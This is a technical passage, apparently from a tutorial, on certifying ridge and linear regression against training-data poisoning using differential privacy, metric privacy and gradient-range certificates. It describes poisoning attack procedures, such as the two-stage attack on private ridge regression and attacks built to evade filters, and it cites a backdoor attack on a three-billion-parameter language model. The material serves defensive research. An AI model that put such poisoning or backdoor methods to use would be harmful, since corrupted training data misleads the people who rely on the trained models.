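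Computing the scores generally takes exponential time, even if the robust estimator is fast. Hopkins and colleagues found polynomial-time versions for the mean and covariance of Gaussian data, and the regression algorithm of Anderson and colleagues belongs to the same family. When δ = 0, the coefficients also need a known limit, because the weights of infinitely many distant candidates would not have a finite sum. Allowing δ > 0 removes this requirement but calls for a stronger kind of robustness. On *every* dataset, the estimator must either refuse to answer or give an answer that a limited number of changes to the data cannot move far.

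### Tighter accounting than group privacy

The group privacy bound allows each poisoned example to multiply the probability of an event by the full factor e^ε. This is accurate for Laplace noise, where k poisoned examples can make a tail event e^(kε) times likelier until its probability reaches one half. With Gaussian noise the attacker gains much less, but the pair (ε, δ) is too coarse to show this.

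A *trade-off function* fully describes how well anyone can tell from a learner's released coefficients whether it was trained on D or D′. For each false-alarm rate on D, it gives the lowest possible miss rate on D′. This also bounds the probability that a poisoned learner's test error exceeds 0.80, because one way to guess is to choose D′ whenever the error exceeds 0.80. The false-alarm rate is then the probability p of exceeding 0.80 on clean data, and the probability after the attack is 1 minus the miss rate, which the trade-off function limits.

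For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and sensitivity Δ, the probability after k replacements is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kΔ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table applies this to an event with a clean probability of 0.001, with the noise set by the usual formula for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Replacements | Limit from group privacy | Limit from the trade-off function |
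|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| 10 | none | 0.15 |
| 20 | none | 0.85 |

A *privacy profile* contains the same information in a different form. It gives the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds at each ε. Each pair gives a valid limit e^ε p + δ, and the owner takes the lowest. For ten replacements and p = 0.001, the best pair is about ε = 4.2 and δ = 0.08, which gives 0.15 again. Group privacy gives only the pair ε = 10 and δ = 0.13.

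*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses profiles to certify image classifiers against attackers who alter both training data and test images. The paper proves how to convert between the two forms even when the relation between datasets is one-directional, as when examples can only be added. Profiles are convenient because existing software can combine them numerically over thousands of training steps and across different kinds of noise. For an attack that makes R changes, the paper certifies each possible mixture of additions and removals separately and takes the worst result, which gives a better limit than one profile covering all the mixtures. It also corrects an earlier certificate for private gradient descent, which did not account for the fact that R changed examples can shift a step's gradient by up to R times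 as much as one can.

The experiments trained image classifiers for eight passes over 50,000 images, or 3,125 steps, with noise three times the clipping limit and random batches of about 128. According to the paper, each step under these conditions behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the noise level divided by the sampling rate. By that approximation, adding or removing one image shifts the outcome by 0.048 standard deviations. A prediction that 90% of training runs agree on remains the majority prediction after any 26 additions or removals, and one that 99% agree on remains so after any 48.

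Most of this carries over to regression, because the accounting concerns the distribution of trained models and does not use classes. The paper's theorem allows any score between 0 and 1 in place of a yes-or-no event, so the score can be a loss divided by its maximum Q. The last step does not carry over, because it checks that one class still gets more votes than any other, and regression has no votes. The median prediction can be used instead. If the noise is Gaussian, the median after k replacements must lie between the Φ(−kΔ/σ) and Φ(kΔ/σ) quantiles of the clean predictions.

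Suppose the owner of the running data adds Gaussian noise to Σx² and Σxy, with λ = 100. One replacement moves the pair by at most 2. After any ten replacements, the median of the noisy slopes lies between 0.435 and 0.475, compared with 0.455 on clean data. The worst attack lowers it to 0.436. The interval does not depend on the amount of noise, because more noise spreads the clean quantiles apart in the same proportion as it reduces kΔ/σ. This median equals the ordinary ridge slope, so the bound from the privacy argument also applies to ridge regression without noise. It is tighter than the earlier formula for k replacements, which allowed a change of 0.027.

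The bound on expected test error depends on how we apply the trade-off function, as it did with e^(kε). With the noise set for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, applying the function once to the average excess error gives a bound of 1.23, while applying it to each tail probability separately gives 0.754, which matches the worst attack's result to three decimals.

When a model has no formula for the quantiles, its owner has to estimate them by training many times, which the paper lists as a limitation of its method. Linear models train quickly enough to be refit thousands of times. Each run adds to the privacy loss, however, so an owner who publishes the median of many runs can still claim the poisoning bound but not the original ε.

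## Comparing ridge and private training on the same data

Ten poisoned examples shift a ridge fit and the centre of an output-perturbed ridge fit by the same amount. With λ = 100 on the running data, and every example, clean or poisoned, limited to |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, the strongest attack turns ten agreeing examples into disagreeing ones. This lowers Σxy from 500 to 480 and the ridge slope by 0.018, from 0.455 to 0.436. Output perturbation fits the same slope and then adds Laplace noise of a fixed scale, so the centre of its output also moves by 0.018. At ε = 1 the noise has scale 0.052 and mean square 0.0053, about 16 times the squared shift of 0.00033.

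The attack raises test error by 0.0020 under either method, which is more than the squared shift because the clean ridge slope is not the best one. The noise in private training adds 2.7 times as much error as the attack, even when there is no attack.

The table compares the methods under this attack. The last column gives the largest change the attack makes in the probability of any outcome, such as "the slope is below 0.44".

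| Method | Clean test error | Test error after the attack | Proved limit on test error | Largest change in a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.755 | 1 |
| Output perturbation, ε = 1 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Output perturbation, ε = 0.1 | 1.285 | 1.287 | 2.09 | 0.017 |
| Noise on Σx² and Σxy, ε = 1 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.91 |
| Noise on Σx² and Σxy, ε = 0.1 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.20 |

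The proved limit for ridge comes from the formula for k replacements, which allows a shift of at most 0.027. The limits for the private methods use only ε and the distribution of the clean test error, multiplying each tail probability by e^(kε) and capping it at 1. This works well when the noise is added to the two sums. For output perturbation it gives limits above 1, which is the error of a model that always predicts 0. Adding the noise's mean square to the ridge limit instead gives a better limit for output perturbation, 0.761 at ε = 1.

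On test error, then, private training never beats ridge here. At best it comes very close.

### What the noise buys

Suppose a lender approves applicants with x = 1 if the model predicts at least 0.44. Ridge regression trained on clean data predicts 0.455, so the lender approves them. After the attack it predicts 0.436 and the lender rejects them, so the attack raises the probability of rejection from 0 to 1. With output perturbation at ε = 1, the probability of rejection is 0.38 on clean data and 0.53 after the attack. The attacker can no longer be sure of the result, but the added noise also makes the lender's decision uncertain when nobody attacks.

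The limit for Laplace noise has a simple formula. If two Laplace distributions have the same scale s and their centres are m apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most

1 − e^(−m/(2s)).

The event that reaches this limit is the released slope landing on one side of the midpoint between the centres. With m = 0.018 and s = 0.052, the limit is 0.16. It covers every event that depends on the released slope, including a prediction at any input and any decision based on one, so the owner does not have to guess what the attacker wants.

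Group privacy gives no useful limit for the same attack. Its factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, would allow an event with a clean probability of 0.00005 to become certain. The true factor on the running data is at most e^0.35, or 1.42. Group privacy gives a much larger factor because it assumes that each of the ten replacements has the largest effect the sensitivity bound allows. Together they would then move the fit by 0.52, but on these data they move it by 0.018. An owner who also promises privacy should not publish the 1.42 figure, because it depends on the data.

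The noise hides less of the attack's effect where the data are sparse. Suppose the model has a second input variable with Σx² = 1, as in the earlier example of a sparse direction, and the attacker replaces ten examples with points where x = 1 for this variable, all other inputs are zero, and y = 1. The variable's coefficient moves by about 0.09, almost twice the noise scale, so the factor is about e^1.7, or 5.7, instead of 1.42.

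Accurate private methods also hide the attack's effect less. Noise on Σx² and Σxy at ε = 1 gives the slope a standard deviation of about 0.005, and the attack moves the slope by more than three times that. The attack therefore changes the probability of some outcomes by 0.91. Setting ε = 0.1 reduces that change to 0.20 and adds only 0.003 to the test error, a much better tradeoff than output perturbation gives.

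The noise added in private training can also produce the bad models that the owner wants to avoid. Ridge never produces a model with a test error above 0.80, with or without the attack. Output perturbation at ε = 1 produces one in 1.9% of runs on clean data and in 2.4% after the attack.

### Privacy that depends on the size of the shift

Mukherjee and Lokam explain in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning* (2023) why standard differential privacy treats a tiny shift like a full replacement: it measures the distance between datasets by counting the examples that differ. *Metric privacy* uses a distance ρ that suits the data instead:

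P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ερ(D, D′)) · P[A(D′) ∈ S].

Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, call this condition Lipschitz privacy, because the logarithm of every probability may change by at most ε per unit of distance. If ρ is the sum of the distances the examples moved, moving ten examples by 0.01 each counts the same as moving one by 0.1. They prove that such a procedure is also αε-differentially private for datasets at most α apart. (Their printed inequality has e^ε where it should have e^(αε).) As with the standard definition, anything computed from the output alone keeps the guarantee.

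Output perturbation for ridge already satisfies a condition of this kind, and the owner does not need to change the algorithm. For one shifted example:

1. Shifting the response by v moves the coefficients by vG⁻¹x, which has length at most B|v|/λ. With B = 1 and λ = 100, this is 0.01 per unit of v.
2. Moving the input changes the coefficients at a rate of at most (b + 2BM)/λ, where M is the limit on ‖θ̂‖. With b = 1 and M = 1.58, this is 0.042 per unit of u. The straight path from the old input to the new one stays within the data limits, so the rate holds all the way.
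3. Dividing both rates by the noise scale, 0.052/ε, limits the factor on any probability to e^(ε(0.81‖u‖ + 0.19|v|)).

If the input and the response both move by at most s, the factor is at most e^(εs). When s is above 1, the ordinary factor e^ε is smaller, so the owner can use that instead. The next table applies this to ten shifted examples at ε = 1. Standard privacy limits the change in a probability to 0.9999 in every row.

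| Limit on each input and response shift | Limit from metric privacy | Worst case on the running data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.12 |

The gap between the columns remains because metric privacy, like standard privacy, must hold for every allowed dataset. But a limit of 0.05 is still useful when each source can distort its data only slightly, as with a sensor whose readings the owner can check to within 0.01. The owner gets this limit without looking at the data.

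Step 1 needs no limit on the responses, because the ridge coefficients are linear in them. An owner who trusts the inputs and worries only about small changes to responses can leave the responses unclipped, but this loses the guarantee against full replacement. Adding noise to Σx² and Σxy, the more accurate method, also satisfies metric privacy, with an exponent of ε(1.25|u| + 0.25|v|) for each example, so it protects almost as well against small shifts.

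Under the standard definition of differential privacy, *staircase* noise, whose density falls in steps, has a lower mean squared error than Laplace noise. Koufogiannis and colleagues point out that staircase noise is not Lipschitz private for any finite ε, because its density jumps at the edge of a step, so even a tiny shift can make some outcomes e^ε times as likely. They prove that Laplace noise has the smallest mean squared error that Lipschitz privacy allows, 2/ε², among procedures that add data-independent noise to a single number.

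Mukherjee and Lokam report that Gaussian noise and noisy gradient descent satisfy metric privacy with little or no modification. Gaussian noise requires a relaxed version of the definition because the ratio of two shifted normal densities has no maximum. The trade-off function for Gaussian noise doesn't need this relaxation. It can use the actual shift of the centre in place of kΔ, so a smaller shift gives a smaller limit.

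### Attacks on private ridge regression

Ma and colleagues attacked private ridge regression on data about 1,598 red wines, with eleven features and a quality score as the response. They scaled every input to length at most 1 and every response to between −1 and 1. They trained the model by objective perturbation and by output perturbation, both with ε = 1, λ = 10 in the convention used here, and a coefficient vector of length at most 2. The attacker chose a wine with the lowest score, then altered up to 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, to try to make the model predict the highest score for the chosen wine.

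The attack has two stages:

1. *Choose the examples.* A "shallow" choice takes those where the attacker's cost has the steepest gradient. A "deep" choice lets every example move, with a small penalty on the distance, and keeps those that moved furthest.
2. *Improve them by gradient descent.* The attacker adjusts the chosen inputs and responses to reduce the expected cost and pulls them back inside the data limits after each step.

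To compute the gradients, the attacker can either draw fresh noise at each step or treat the noise as zero and attack ordinary ridge in place of the private learner. Combined with the two ways of choosing examples, this gives four attacks. Because the private learner is random, Ma and colleagues estimated how well each attack worked by training many times on the poisoned data and averaging the results.

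The attacks reduced the attacker's cost against both kinds of private training. Deep selection with fresh noise was generally the most effective of the four attacks. In a separate classification test with 317 synthetic points, the attacks became more effective as the number of altered points grew from 20 to 100 and, with 100 altered points, as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

A gap remained between the best attack and the theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that the limit might be loose because it depends only on ε and not on how the learner works, or that their attacks might not be strong enough.

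For the wine data, the gap is unsurprising because the limit is so weak. An attacker who alters k wines can multiply the cost by no less than e^(−kε), but for 20 wines at ε = 1 that is already 2 × 10⁻⁹, which no experiment at that ε could come near.

The attacker's cost is half the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Under output perturbation, its expected value is the cost for ordinary ridge plus half the variance that the noise gives the prediction. Poisoning affects only the ridge part, so the expected cost cannot fall below half that variance, however many wines the attacker alters. The best attack on ordinary ridge is therefore also the best attack on output perturbation, and drawing fresh noise during the attack helps only through luck in the search.

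The noise may have been very large. With λ = 10 and the limits above, the sensitivity bound is 2(1 + 2)/10 = 0.6. Noise scaled to this bound has an average squared length of 11 × 12 × 0.36, or about 48, while the coefficients have length at most 2. A prediction at an input of length 1 would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1, although the responses range only from −1 to 1. That much noise makes the learner hard to steer, but it also makes the predictions unusable. Attack costs alone are therefore weak evidence of whether private training is a good defence, and a test should also report the clean error.

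### Certificates for gradient descent

The ridge formulas assume that the owner solves the least-squares problem exactly. An owner who runs a fixed number of gradient steps, or trains a neural network, needs another kind of certificate. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues follow a range of possible values for every coefficient through the whole of training. Each step of their fastest version works like this:

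1. For every example in the batch, compute the smallest and largest gradient that any coefficients in the current ranges could produce.
2. Work out how much further the attacker could push each gradient by shifting that example within the limits on its input and response.
3. For each coefficient, add the k largest of these pushes to the total, separately for the upper and lower ends.
4. Update the ranges with the resulting smallest and largest average gradient.

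If the attacker can replace examples entirely, the owner has to clip gradients, because a replaced example could otherwise have an arbitrarily large gradient. The certificate holds for one dataset, one starting point and one order of the examples. It allows the attacker to alter k examples in every batch, which is a stronger attack than altering k in the whole dataset. Computing the certificate usually less than doubles the training time.

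The ranges can become very wide. Suppose the owner of the running data fits OLS by gradient descent, starting from a slope of 0 and taking ten steps of size 0.5 on the full dataset, and the attacker can shift ten responses by up to 2. Each step of ordinary gradient descent halves the distance between any two slopes. The range method instead multiplies the width of the range by 1.5 and adds 0.02, because it treats the slope inside the gradient and the slope being updated as if they could differ. After ten steps the range runs from −0.63 to 1.63, although the attacker can only reach slopes between 0.48 and 0.52. With a single step of size 1, the range method would give exactly 0.48 to 0.52.

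This is consistent with the experience of Sosnin and colleagues, who often needed large batches or few passes over the data to get meaningful guarantees. They trained small neural networks on a dataset of household electricity use, with batches of 10,000, and computed upper and lower limits on the mean squared error during training. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, the limits remained informative even when the attacker could shift 10,000 examples. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees, and a higher learning rate made the limits deteriorate faster.

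They also certified a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They first trained it on several driving videos, then updated its last layers on a video with difficult lighting, where the attacker could shift the responses. The update reduced the error on that video, but the certified limit worsened as more examples became open to attack. How fast it worsened depended strongly on the size of the allowed shift, which standard differential privacy does not use.

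Tighter ranges take much more computing. On a small classifier with ten coefficients, 128 training examples and one flipped label, the fast method took 2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. A slower method, which treats all of training as a single optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin and colleagues extend this second approach to include test-time evaluation, so that it finds the exact worst case. They tested it on linear regression, using ten input variables from 320 patients to predict a measure of diabetes progression. The attacker could shift 50 responses by up to 0.5 to keep the average training loss as high as possible throughout training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. On a classification task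 with 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid bound, but not an exact one. Earlier methods gave only trivial guarantees on datasets this small.

For linear regression, the largest change an attacker can cause in one prediction can sometimes be computed without a solver. If the attacker can change only the responses and the owner does not clip gradients, the coefficients after any fixed sequence of gradient steps are linear in the responses. The largest change is then V times the sum of the k largest weights, as for OLS and ridge, except that the weights now depend on the steps. A solver becomes useful when the attacker can change the inputs or targets a loss instead of a single prediction.

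The certificate depends on the shift limits and the actual data, and the trained model needs no noise, whereas differential privacy covers every dataset and every outcome. Sosnin and colleagues also combine the two by using the ranges to show that one example can hardly change a particular prediction, then adding noise to the prediction instead of the model. Noise scaled directly to that local sensitivity would not be private, so they use a smoothed version of the sensitivity.

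### Private training as a defence in other models

The closest recent tests of private training against poisoning are on classifiers and language models. *Amulet* (2025), a Python library for testing how a defence against one risk affects other risks, includes a backdoor attack on a model with three billion parameters. Private gradient descent at ε = 1 suppressed the backdoor when there were few poisoned examples, and reduced accuracy on ordinary test data by less than eight percentage points. The protection weakened as the number of poisoned examples grew, as group privacy predicts. A test at only one poisoning rate could therefore make the defence look much better or much worse than it is.

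*Amulet* also describes two earlier studies with less favourable results. In one, private models were sometimes more vulnerable than undefended models, because the privacy noise and the poisoning reduced accuracy on the same examples. The other attributed the whole benefit to gradient clipping, and the settings that worked had an ε too large to give any certificate.

The second finding fits the calculation for the running data, where clipping and the ridge penalty keep the shift at 0.018 and the noise does not reduce it.

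Another certified defence splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote, so one altered example can affect only one vote. For digit classification with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues compared their ranges with published results for such an ensemble. The ensemble had stronger guarantees in every case, but it used 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computing, while the ranges took a few seconds. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also uses ensembles, with 100 to 200 parts, as a baseline for private gradient descent. In regression, the owner could take the median of the models' predictions instead of a vote, without clipping anything.

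### Choosing between them

Clipping and ridge are enough if the owner mainly cares about test error or the size of prediction changes, the data limits B and b come from outside the dataset, and the smallest eigenvalue μ of XᵀX + λI is much larger than kB². The owner can then compare the bound 2kRB/(μ − kB²) with the largest change they can accept. On the running data with λ = 100, the bound guarantees that the slope moves by less than 0.1 for up to 36 replaced examples, while the true limit is close to 55.

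Adding noise to this fit only to reduce poisoning damage would be a mistake, since it raises the test error with and without an attack. Private training is worth considering for other reasons:

- *The people in the data need privacy anyway.* The owner then gets the poisoning guarantee at no further cost.
- *A small change could flip an important decision.* If the prediction is close to a cut-off, noise prevents the attacker from being certain of the result. The owner has to accept that the decision is partly random for everybody near the cut-off.
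- *The guarantee has to exist before the data do.* The ε describes the training procedure, so it also applies to data that the owner has not collected yet. The ridge formula needs μ and θ̂ from a particular dataset.

When the owner refits a model as new data arrive, an attacker may watch each version before choosing the next poisoned example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates for attackers who observe the learning algorithm and adapt, motivated partly by language models trained on user feedback. The ridge limit for a given dataset already covers an attacker who knows everything, so watching does not help an attacker exceed it. With private training, the owner must draw new noise for each release, because the guarantee fails against an attacker who already knows the noise.

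### Tests that give the wrong answer

Noise can hide a successful attack from the person running the test. Suppose the owner trains output-perturbed ridge at ε = 1 once on the clean running data and once after the worst ten replacements, which lower the slope by 0.018 on average. In 41% of such pairs, the poisoned model has the higher slope. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.073, so the owner would need about 130 runs on each dataset for the shift to be twice its standard error.

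Testing with a weak attack also makes any defence look better than it is. Replacing ten random examples with random corners of the allowed square lowers the ridge slope by 0.0045 on average, a quarter of the drop the worst attack causes. For ridge with clipped data, the owner can avoid this by calculating the worst case.

Defences that filter out suspicious examples are harder to test, because the most damaging attack on an undefended model may be the easiest one to filter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested attacks on ridge regression using four real datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. Their attacker maximises a weighted mix of the damage and the chance of escaping notice, and does not know which defence the owner uses. The defences were TRIM, the Huber loss and SEVER, which removes examples with unusual gradients. When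 the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%, but made the model worse at higher ones. Against the least conspicuous attacks, most defences were worse than no defence.

Inconspicuous attacks do less damage to an undefended model, so an evaluator who ranks attacks by that damage would leave them out and overrate the filters. Private training and clipping with ridge both avoid this problem because their guarantees cover every example within the data limits, conspicuous or not.

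The test set can also be poisoned, which easily happens if the owner collects one dataset and splits it at random. Suppose the attacker has changed 100 of the running example's 1,000 data points from agreeing to disagreeing, and the test set has the same proportions of agreeing and disagreeing points as the poisoned training set. OLS then fits a slope of 0.3.

| Model | Error on clean test data | Error on poisoned test data |
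|---|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data, slope 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Fitted to poisoned data, slope 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The poisoned model scores better than the clean one on the poisoned test set, so an owner who compared defences on that set would choose the one that fit the poisoned data most closely. To compare the defences properly, the owner needs test examples from a source the attacker cannot reach, even if there are only a few.
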